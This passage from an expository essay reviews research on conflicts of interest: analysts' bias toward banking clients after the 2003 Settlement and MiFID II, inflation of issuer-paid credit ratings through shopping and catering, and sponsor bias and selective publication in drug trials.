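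The Settlement coincided with scandal, falling share prices and new industry-wide rules, so comparing advice before and after 2003 can't isolate its effect. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) reports a better comparison. She, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller compared the 12 sanctioned banks with banks that faced the same market and industry-wide rules but had not joined the Settlement. They measured how far each recommendation between 1998 and 2009 departed from the median of all analysts covering the share, and tested whether affiliated analysts were more favourable.

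Before the Settlement, both groups of banks favoured their clients. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks. The remaining bias there came only from analysts who had worked at those banks before the Settlement, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, the bias remained strong, and both existing and newly hired analysts continued to favour clients. Larocque concludes that the Settlement raised the expected cost of biased research, while the industry-wide rules did little at large banks that had escaped sanctions.

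The 12 sanctioned banks had received the most scrutiny and bad publicity, so they might have changed more than their rivals even without the Settlement's terms. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the chaperones and new pay rules. But it does show that the bias was avoidable even for banks that had companies as clients, since the sanctioned banks kept that business and largely lost the bias.

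Some favouritism towards clients may also reflect analysts' knowledge. After the Settlement, analysts began to label their best ideas "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* reports that these were more likely than ordinary "buys" to be shares of banking clients, yet had greater investment value. The worst top picks, however, were more likely to reflect a strategic motive, and institutional investors were better than small investors at telling good top picks from bad ones.

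The Settlement's special restrictions have ended. The SEC, the US regulator, agreed to drop them on 5 December 2025 (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court approved the change in the Morgan Stanley case 11 days later. Robert Cook, head of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, defended the decision in *Time to Move On* (2026). He argued that FINRA's Rule 2241 now covers the surviving Settlement banks and more than 250 other firms. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the chaperones were still necessary.

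Larocque's results give Levitt some support, because the earlier industry-wide rules failed to remove the bias at banks outside the Settlement. But her data end six years before FINRA strengthened those rules in 2015, so her results can't show how well the current version works. Cook points to a 2014 share offering in which analysts at both Settlement banks and other firms improperly solicited business. The case shows the Settlement did not prevent every violation, but it is little evidence of how often either set of rules succeeded. FINRA's October 2026 agenda includes a plan to streamline its research rules, so the remaining protections may change too.

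### Europe's attempt to separate research from trading

The Settlement covered banking fees but not trading commissions. A European fund manager could still pay for research by sending trades to the analyst's firm, and the manager's clients paid the commission without seeing how much of it went on research. From January 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules required managers to pay for research and trading separately, so they had to either charge clients openly for research or pay for it themselves.

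Fang and colleagues compared European companies with North American ones before and after the change. Fewer analysts covered the European companies, but individual analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate and share prices responded more to their recommendations. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota estimated that coverage fell by 7.67%, according to *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020), Columbia Business School's summary of their work.

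Researchers disagree about which analysts left. Guo and Mota found that less accurate analysts tended to drop out. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II Unbundling and Sell Side Analyst Research*, found that more accurate and experienced analysts were more likely to leave, often for jobs at fund managers. Both studies found that the remaining analysts' forecasts improved. Fang and colleagues also found the improvement in samples with the same analysts throughout, so the departure of weak forecasters can't fully explain it.

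The improvement also doesn't prove that trading commissions had biased the earlier forecasts. MiFID II made fund managers choosier about research, and the remaining analysts had to compete for their money. Analysts might have become less optimistic, but they might also have worked harder, which would reduce the noise in their forecasts. A different way of paying for research can therefore improve it, but the gains in accuracy don't establish how much of the improvement came from removing the conflict.

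European lawmakers have since made separate payment optional because they were worried that the amount of research was falling. In 2021 they allowed joint payment for research on companies worth up to €1 billion, but the decline continued, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026). Since 6 June 2026, EU rules have let fund managers choose joint or separate payment for research on companies of any size. Managers must tell clients which method they use and must assess the quality of the research every year. The UK has allowed joint payment since August 2024. The investor group BETTER FINANCE (2025) objected that the EU's change would again make costs harder for clients to see and would reverse a rule meant to stop research from influencing where managers send their trades.

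Studies disagree about which companies lost the most coverage. Fang and colleagues found that smaller companies were more likely to lose analysts, but Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, found that the decline was mostly among large companies, which usually have analysts to spare. If Guo and Mota are right, separate payment did less damage to small companies than its critics feared.

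The EU is also encouraging research that the covered company pays for, which creates a more direct conflict of interest than trading commissions do. According to the law firm Linklaters, the EU's new code of conduct bars a company from ending the contract early because it dislikes the research or the recommendation. The analyst may still worry about whether the company will renew the contract.

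## Letting the client choose the evaluator: credit ratings

A borrower seeking a credit rating normally learns the rating before the public does and can then decide whether to pay for it, whereas a company usually sees a stock analyst's report when everyone else does. Until the 1970s investors paid for ratings, but the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, now all use the issuer-pays model. The issuer may be a company borrowing money or a bank that packages loans into securities for sale.

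### How an issuer buys a rating

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the process for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income pays investors in a fixed order. The investors in the safest layer, or tranche, are first in line, so that tranche can earn the top rating of AAA even if many of the loans are risky. A rating typically goes through five steps:

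1. The bank arranging the deal sends an outline to one or more agencies. It can often predict the result, because the agencies let banks use their rating software free of charge.
2. An agency that takes the work estimates how likely each tranche is to default. The bank and the agency may argue about the assumptions.
3. The bank learns the provisional rating. It can accept it, change the deal, or pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency.
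4. If the bank accepts, the agency publishes the rating and investors buy the securities.
5. The agency's surveillance analysts follow the loans and change the rating if necessary.

Much of the agency's income depends on the third step. The SEC found that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating (quoted in Efing and Hau, 2015, *Structured Debt Ratings*). S&P sometimes charged more than $1 million for a single offering, according to US Senate figures reported by Bloomberg News (2012).

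Letting the issuer choose can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate, with independent errors whose standard deviation is one notch, the gap between neighbouring grades such as A and A−. An issuer that asks all three and pays for the most favourable rating will get one that is 0.85 notches too high on average. This practice, called rating shopping, turns random errors into an upward bias, which grows as the agencies disagree more.

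An agency can also loosen its standards to win or keep business, which researchers call catering. Regulators could end shopping by making issuers publish every provisional rating, but that wouldn't stop agencies from catering.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* They found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the gap disappeared after S&P switched. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in how safe bonds were can't explain why the gap disappeared.

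S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only where S&P could expect higher fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

S&P became more generous, but its earlier ratings might have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared ratings from the same period with what later happened to the borrowers. After adopting issuer-pays, the agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer improves the flow of private information.

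Both studies could be right, because an agency can become better at ranking borrowers while also becoming too generous to some of them. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found fits pressure from clients, but it doesn't rule out better information as an explanation. One of their signs of a greater conflict was lower credit quality, and private documents are probably most useful for judging riskier borrowers. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that having issuers pay made ratings of ordinary corporate bonds worse overall in the 1970s.

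### Mortgage securities and other structured debt

The evidence of damage is much stronger for structured debt, which includes CDOs and mortgage-backed securities. Some of it is anecdotal, such as a rating analyst's email saying that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the SEC found only a few such messages among more than two million, so the statistical studies are more informative.

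Griffin and Tang had data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model supported. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added 12.1 percentage points on average. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero.

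CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which is hard to explain if the adjustments were corrections rather than favours. Analysts may know things that the model leaves out, and if the model makes random errors, its lowest results are probably too low. But adjustments made for those reasons should have made the ratings more accurate. Neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance could explain the adjustments. Griffin and Tang (2012), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

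The agency also departed from its stated default standards. Of the AAA-rated CDOs sold before April 2007, only 1.4% met its standard for AAA, and most of the others met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, the lowest category above junk, if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

This study shows that the agency's discretion made its ratings worse. It can't show how much of the leniency came from the wish to please issuers, because it has no comparison with CDOs whose issuers mattered less to the agency. Efing and Hau made that kind of comparison by measuring how much structured-debt business each issuer gave each of the three agencies, and testing whether issuers got better ratings from the agencies they gave more business. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch between 1999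 and 2011.

Their main sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs, mostly from European deals. They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors normally demanded for those grades, and adjusted for loan arrears, cash reserves, insurance and lasting differences between issuers. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business improved the deal's rating on this scale by 41% of the average. All three agencies favoured their bigger clients, especially on complex deals and during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006.

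Shopping could produce some of this correlation, because an issuer may send more business to an agency whose models already suit its deals. But catering seems to have occurred too. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compared AAA-rated CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P with tranches rated by only one of them, and found that the tranches with two ratings defaulted more often. If shopping were the only problem, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, since the missing rating may have been an unfavourable one that the issuer rejected. Each agency also made upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, as an agency trying to keep the deal would do.

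Some investors apparently suspected favouritism. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), as described by Efing and Hau, found that investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share. This evidence is indirect because it measures investors' distrust of the ratings rather than the ratings' errors.

### Why structured debt was more vulnerable than corporate bonds

Thousands of companies sell bonds, most of them only occasionally, so losing one usually does a rating agency little harm. In structured debt, a few banks brought deal after deal to the same agencies. An agency that gave a harsh rating could lose that bank's future deals as well as the current fee. S&P gave its commercial staff a role in discussing rating criteria. A 2004 memo, which Efing and Hau quote from a US Justice Department lawsuit, recommended that managers responsible for client relationships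 be "consulted for client information and feedback".

Complicated deals took agencies more work to rate properly, and outsiders found it harder to tell a bad rating from a reasonable disagreement. Agencies using different assumptions would also disagree more about these deals, which makes shopping for ratings more profitable. Unlike an ordinary company, a bank could run its deal through the agency's software and redesign it until it just passed, which let it exploit any error that made the model too generous.

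Few loans defaulted during the boom, so inflated ratings became apparent only years later. About 90% of the AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages from 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk, according to Bloomberg News. *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (Goff, 2011) reports that over a 30-year period, 27.2% of the structured securities that Moody's had rated A defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds with the same rating.

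Those figures overstate the effect of payment. House prices fell across the United States at once, and the agencies' models had underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. Honest agencies using the same models would also have made huge errors. The comparisons between large and small clients are a better measure of the effect of payment, although they miss any leniency the agencies showed to all clients.

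### Reluctance to downgrade ordinary companies

The agencies argued that their ratings were inaccurate only for structured products, because those products were complex. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on a simpler kind of debt, company loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion loan to Disney in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing. A further downgrade to A− would have raised the interest rate by 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year.

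These steps differ between loans and between grades, so the amount a client would lose from a downgrade by the same agency varies over time. Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 such loans to 510 borrowers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade reduced the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points, from an average of about 2.6%. The effect was larger when the client was likely to bring the agency more business, and also when that agency's rating was the one that set the interest rate.

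Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because the comparisons follow the same borrowers after they have taken out their loans. The result also seems unlikely to come from companies choosing this kind of loan because they expected to do well. It held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different periods of the same loan, and companies facing expensive downgrades did not go on to outperform others. Those companies were also closer to default than others with the same rating. The pattern did not appear in loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings. Agencies evidently cater to clients even without complexity, though complexity may make catering worse.

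### Paying a rater through another service

Rating fees often follow a fixed schedule, which limits how much more an issuer can pay for a favourable rating. Consulting fees are easier to adjust. In 2010 India began requiring rating agencies to disclose which issuers bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk or restructuring debt. *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) uses these disclosures to compare ratings of the same issuer by different agencies, including local subsidiaries of Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

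An agency that sold an issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the gap widened by another 0.3 notches for each standard-deviation increase in the fees the issuer paid.

Baghai and Becker used defaults to test whether the higher ratings were correct, since an agency that consults for a client may learn good things about it that other agencies don't know. If the ratings had been correct, these clients should have defaulted about as often as other companies with the same rating. They defaulted much more often, and the difference increased with the fees. A company that buys advice on restructuring its debt may well be in trouble already, but an accurate rating would have reflected that.

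The Indian data can't establish that consulting fees matter more than rating fees, because issuers that buy consulting also tend to pay an agency more in total. The bias may depend on the client's total value to the agency. Either way, a rule based only on the rating fee would underestimate the conflict.

A client's money can also influence a rater whom the client did not choose. Investors pay for most ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. In 2019 Moody's bought a majority stake in one ESG rater, Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings business of another, RobecoSAM. Both ESG ratings businesses then belonged to firms that companies were already paying for credit ratings.

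Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, used more than 25,000 ratings to compare scores before and after credit rating agencies bought the ESG raters. The ESG scores of the agencies' credit-rating clients rose by about 17% of a standard deviation. They rose more for companies with closer ties to the parent agency and less for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record. The scores also became worse at predicting later ESG news, which suggests that the increase didn't come from useful information the raters gained from their new parents. The bias is modest, but it matters because the commercial ties came from takeovers, so shopping by the rated companies can't explain it.

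### What private access is worth

The best evidence in favour of issuer-pays comes from accounting fraud, where the public figures are false and access to private information should be most valuable. Huang, Wang and Pepa Kraft studied 177 American fraud cases between 1999 and 2018. All the companies had ratings from both S&P, which they paid, and Egan-Jones, which investors paid. On average, S&P took its first negative action, such as a downgrade, 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did.

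S&P's analysts could see a company's budgets, forecasts and loan agreements under confidentiality agreements. They could also visit its sites and question its executives. Huang and Wang suggest that analysts can notice evasive answers and other indirect signs of fraud in these meetings, even though a dishonest company would be unlikely to hand over proof.

The researchers also added each agency's negative actions to a statistical model that predicted fraud from public data:

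| Change in the model's results | Adding S&P | Adding Egan-Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Companies classified correctly | +2.5% | +1.0% |
| Honest companies wrongly flagged | −2.5% | −1.0% |
| Frauds missed | −1.8% | +0.8% |

Adding S&P's ratings improved the model slightly. The original model classified only 54% of companies correctly, so it remained a poor fraud detector even with the ratings. S&P is also a far larger company than Egan-Jones, so its advantage may come partly from its resources rather than its access.

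Other evidence favours ratings that investors pay for. Efing and Hau cite Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), who found that Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, was more accurate and timely than Moody's. These results may differ because public accounts reveal much more about an honest company in decline than about one that is lying. The difference may also reflect the particular agencies, since each study compares only one agency of each kind.

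An independent agency could be valuable even if it is less well informed, because investors can compare its ratings with issuer-paid ones. Herpfer and Maturana cite Xia (2014) as evidence that investor-paid ratings can discipline issuer-paid ones. Adding another issuer-paid agency may weaken that discipline by giving issuers one more agency to choose from, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) found when Fitch expanded.

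Having investors pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. An investor who owns a bond benefits from a high rating, and one who has bet against it benefits from a low rating. The SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know its clients' investment positions. In an experiment, investor-paid raters tended to favour their clients' positions, but less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating.

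### Analysts who leave to work for clients

A rating analyst can also profit from pleasing an issuer by getting a better-paid job there. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who moved to companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark, they found that these analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving. The analysts' ratings of other companies showed no such inflation, so they probably weren't just more optimistic than their colleagues.

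Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion by looking at all analysts, including those who stayed. Her data cover 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 ratings of structured debt issued between 2000 and 2009. She compared analysts who rated similar securities at the same time, and measured their errors by how much a separate Moody's team later changed the ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank.

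The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf looked at times when banks were hiring more, and at analysts whose colleagues who started in the same year had left for banks. She estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of being hired improved an analyst's accuracy by about 40%.

Her results do not contradict those of Cornaggia and colleagues. General optimism didn't improve an analyst's prospects, but a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its deals. The two studies differ mainly in whom they compare. Cornaggia and colleagues selected analysts who joined companies they had rated, the group in which favours should be most common. But in Kempf's 2017 draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating at the time as one whose products they were.

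Kempf therefore prefers banning analysts from joining clients they recently rated to banning them from joining banks in general. This seems sensible, because analysts would still have a reason to impress the industry but less reason to flatter one client. However, she compared Moody's analysts only with each other, so she could not detect errors they all shared. The most accurate analyst at Moody's in 2006 could have rated mortgage securities far too generously. Evidence that individual analysts had good career incentives doesn't show that the agency's own incentives were sound.

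### Reform after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for the US government to penalise rating agencies and for investors to sue them. It also required agencies to disclose when analysts left for issuers they had helped to rate, and to review those analysts' earlier work. In later settlements with the Justice Department, S&P and Moody's acknowledged breaking their own standards on structured debt.

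The European Union put the agencies under a single supervisor in 2011. Since 2013, it has required issuers of structured debt to obtain and publish ratings from at least two agencies, and agencies to submit their ratings to a public website.

The two-rating rule should reduce shopping but not end it. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, an issuer that had to publish two ratings would choose the best two, which would be 0.42 notches too high on average instead of 0.85. A cautious investor could avoid this bias by relying on the lower of the two, which is the middle rating of the three and is unbiased on average. But if the issuer had asked four agencies, even the lower published rating would be 0.30 notches too high on average.

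*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) tested for both problems in 12,469 European securities issued between 1998 and 2018. Karimov and colleagues treat identical ratings from all the agencies as a possible sign of catering. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest on securities with identical ratings. Signs of shopping persisted, especially for securities with few ratings. These tests measure what worried investors, not whether the ratings were accurate, so catering may have declined or investors may have stopped worrying about it. The paper also leaves open whether the new rules or the crisis itself caused the change.

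The American evidence is mixed. Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008, whereas Egan-Jones did not. But Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' reluctance to impose expensive downgrades remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after the settlements. Heavier penalties may have made S&P more careful about disasters that lead to lawsuits, while it could still delay ordinary downgrades without being sued.

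Issuers still choose and pay the major agencies in 2026, though critics have proposed ending both practices. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings, But Maybe*, objects that removing the incentive to inflate ratings wouldn't be enough to make them accurate. An agency without a contract with the issuer might also lose the private information that helped S&P detect fraud. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to give certain confidential information to every agency, including those that investors pay.

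## Choosing the question and what gets published: drug trials

A bond issuer can choose which agency's opinion investors see. The sponsor of a drug trial has more control, because it usually decides what to compare its drug with, which patients to include, what to measure and whether to publish. It can therefore get a favourable result even when the researchers record every measurement honestly.

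Good trials leave little room for the kind of bias the forensic experts showed. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking which drug. An assessor who favors the sponsor's drug can't tell which patients to rate more generously. Any bias therefore has to come mainly from the trial's design or what the sponsor does with the results.

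### How to win without false data

A sponsor can choose a question whose answer it can predict. After regulators approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the company ran a trial to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist, who counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

The choice of patients can also determine a trial's result. In 1996 an analysis without company funding concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer had tested it on seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help. Both conclusions could be correct, but a headline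 that St John's wort doesn't work would mislead someone with mild depression.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked for such choices in trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Dose was a common problem. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that high doses of risperidone caused more side effects, such as tremor and stiffness, without working any better. Its maker's own trials used 2 to 6 mg a day, but competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. A trial comparing risperidone with ziprasidone excluded the 4 mg dose that experts had come to recommend. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

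Patients can start olanzapine at full strength, but doctors have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps. A short trial comparing olanzapine with either drug may therefore end before the slower drug has had enough time to show its effect.

Researchers can also choose how to analyse the results. Many patients drop out of schizophrenia trials. One standard method uses each dropout's last recorded score, and another counts only the patients who remain. Heres and colleagues cite a trial of sertindole against risperidone in which the first method showed no significant difference, so the report featured the second, which did show one. Some trials were designed only to show that a drug was about as good as its rival, and two of them required little more than 60% of the rival's effect.

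If a trial measures several outcomes, the sponsor can emphasise whichever turned out best. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, but the chance that at least one will is 22%. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, found 11 journal articles that presented a positive result as if it were the main one, when the outcome chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome.

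Many doctors read only a paper's abstract, where careful wording can make a mixed result look better. The abstract of a trial comparing quetiapine with risperidone gave details and a significance test for the side effects that favoured the sponsor's drug, but reported those that counted against it without a test.

Finally, a company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone before approving it. Two were positive and five negative, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), and only the two positive trials were published in journals.

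### Sponsored trials compared with others

Heres and colleagues tested whether abstracts of drug trials usually favoured the sponsor's drug. They replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them.

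This simple count can't show which design choices mattered. Heres and colleagues call their explanations speculative and describe most of the problems as subtle. They also found that the industry trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. Not every company's claim was false. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies and checked for bias, found that olanzapine was more effective than risperidone, quetiapine and two other rivals.

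The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

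| | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times as likely | 1.05 to 1.50 |

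If half of independent studies favoured a product, the first ratio would imply that about 64% of sponsored ones did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful, because it rests on only four papers. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

The industry studies did as well as others on random assignment, on hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, on follow-up and on selective reporting, and they did better on blinding. These usual measures of quality test whether a trial's methods were a fair way to answer its question. A perfectly randomised and blinded trial that uses too high a dose of risperidone will correctly measure the effects of that dose and score well. A reviewer who scores a published trial also cannot tell from its methods whether the company ran three others and left them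 unpublished.

More recent evidence supports this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be unusually high because researchers may cite successful trials more often. The evidence is weaker for reviews that summarise many trials. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' financial conflicts were associated with different results, but they advised readers to treat the conclusions of conflicted reviews sceptically.

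None of these comparisons allows for the possibility that companies have better drugs to test.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs, using a main sample of 509 published trials. For example, several groups tested the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo. When its maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of two points. The maker's involvement was therefore associated with a gap 14 points larger.

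Across all the pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in the trial. This is 49% of the average advantage, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, compared with an average of 24%.

The 49% figure combines two kinds of comparison. The effect was 83% when the two trials were funded by different companies, and 39% when an industry-funded trial was compared with one that had no industry funding. A larger effect between rivals makes sense, because they push the result in opposite directions, while a university has no particular reason to favour either drug. So 39% is the better estimate of how far a sponsored trial departs from a neutral one.

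Oostrom then compared the designs of sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs, and found them closely alike in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. The differences she could measure explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the confidence interval ran from −38% to 45%. Heres and colleagues found many questionable doses in trials of schizophrenia drugs, but those drugs made up only about a quarter of Oostrom's data, so the two results may not conflict. For schizophrenia drugs alone, she could not distinguish the sponsorship effect from zero. Her data also lacked some features of design, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. And because she held the competing drug constant, her estimate leaves out whatever sponsors gain by choosing a weak competitor.

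### Trials the regulator saw and doctors didn't

Unpublished trials explain more of the effect. Researchers usually can't study them, but a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA in advance which trials it will use in its application and how it will analyse the results. It must later hand over the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

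| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The FDA had counted 38 positive results out of 74, or 51%. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals inflated it by 32%.

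Turner and colleagues' figures show roughly how much of that inflation came from missing trials and how much from flattering reports. The average benefit was 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's own numbers for only the trials that reached a journal. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and how the articles reported the published trials accounts for the other 0.04.

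Although selective publication exaggerated the drugs' benefits, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, an analysis of 522 published and unpublished trials, found that all 21 drugs worked better than a placebo, mostly by a modest amount.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies were mainly responsible. Good results made publication much more likely when the drug's maker was involved in the trial, but made little difference when it was not. If journals had simply been rejecting dull findings, the pattern should have been similar in both groups of trials.

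Oostrom also estimated how much smaller the sponsorship effect would be if every trial were public. Adding the 77 unpublished trials in her data reduced the effect by 20%. But there are probably many more unpublished trials, because she could find results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. If there are four unpublished trials for every one in her data, the reduction is about 50%. If there are four trials for every one in her whole sample, published or not, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%.

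The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions, and Oostrom stresses that the estimates are imprecise. Some registered trials may never have finished and so had no results to hide. Still, a company can gain a lot by hiding only a few trials. If it runs four identical trials of two equally good drugs and, as in rating shopping, publishes only the most favourable result, that result will overstate the company's drug by about one standard error on average.

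### What registration changed

Registration makes this kind of selection easier to detect. Researchers enter a trial in a public database and state its main outcome before they enrol patients. Anyone can then see whether the trial went unpublished or its main outcome changed. A group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication for trials starting from July 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies and universities to report the results of many trials. Enforcement of the law was weak. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of trials complied, and the government had never imposed a fine by then.

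The sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data was significantly smaller after 2005. It was also smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones, though that evidence was weaker. Norms about openness were changing at the same time, so she could not isolate the effect of registration.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the FDA comparison for four antidepressants that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials without a positive result, up from 11% for the older drugs by the new study's count. The average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. However, the newer trials were about three times as large, which reduces chance variation and leaves companies less to gain by selecting results. The larger trials alone could explain much of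 the fall in inflation, but not the more accurate reporting of trials without a positive result.

Older publication practices also continued. Two trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA considered negative appeared together in one article that reported a significant benefit. The five unpublished vilazodone trials had no registry number, so a doctor searching the public database would not have found them.

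*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much larger change. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

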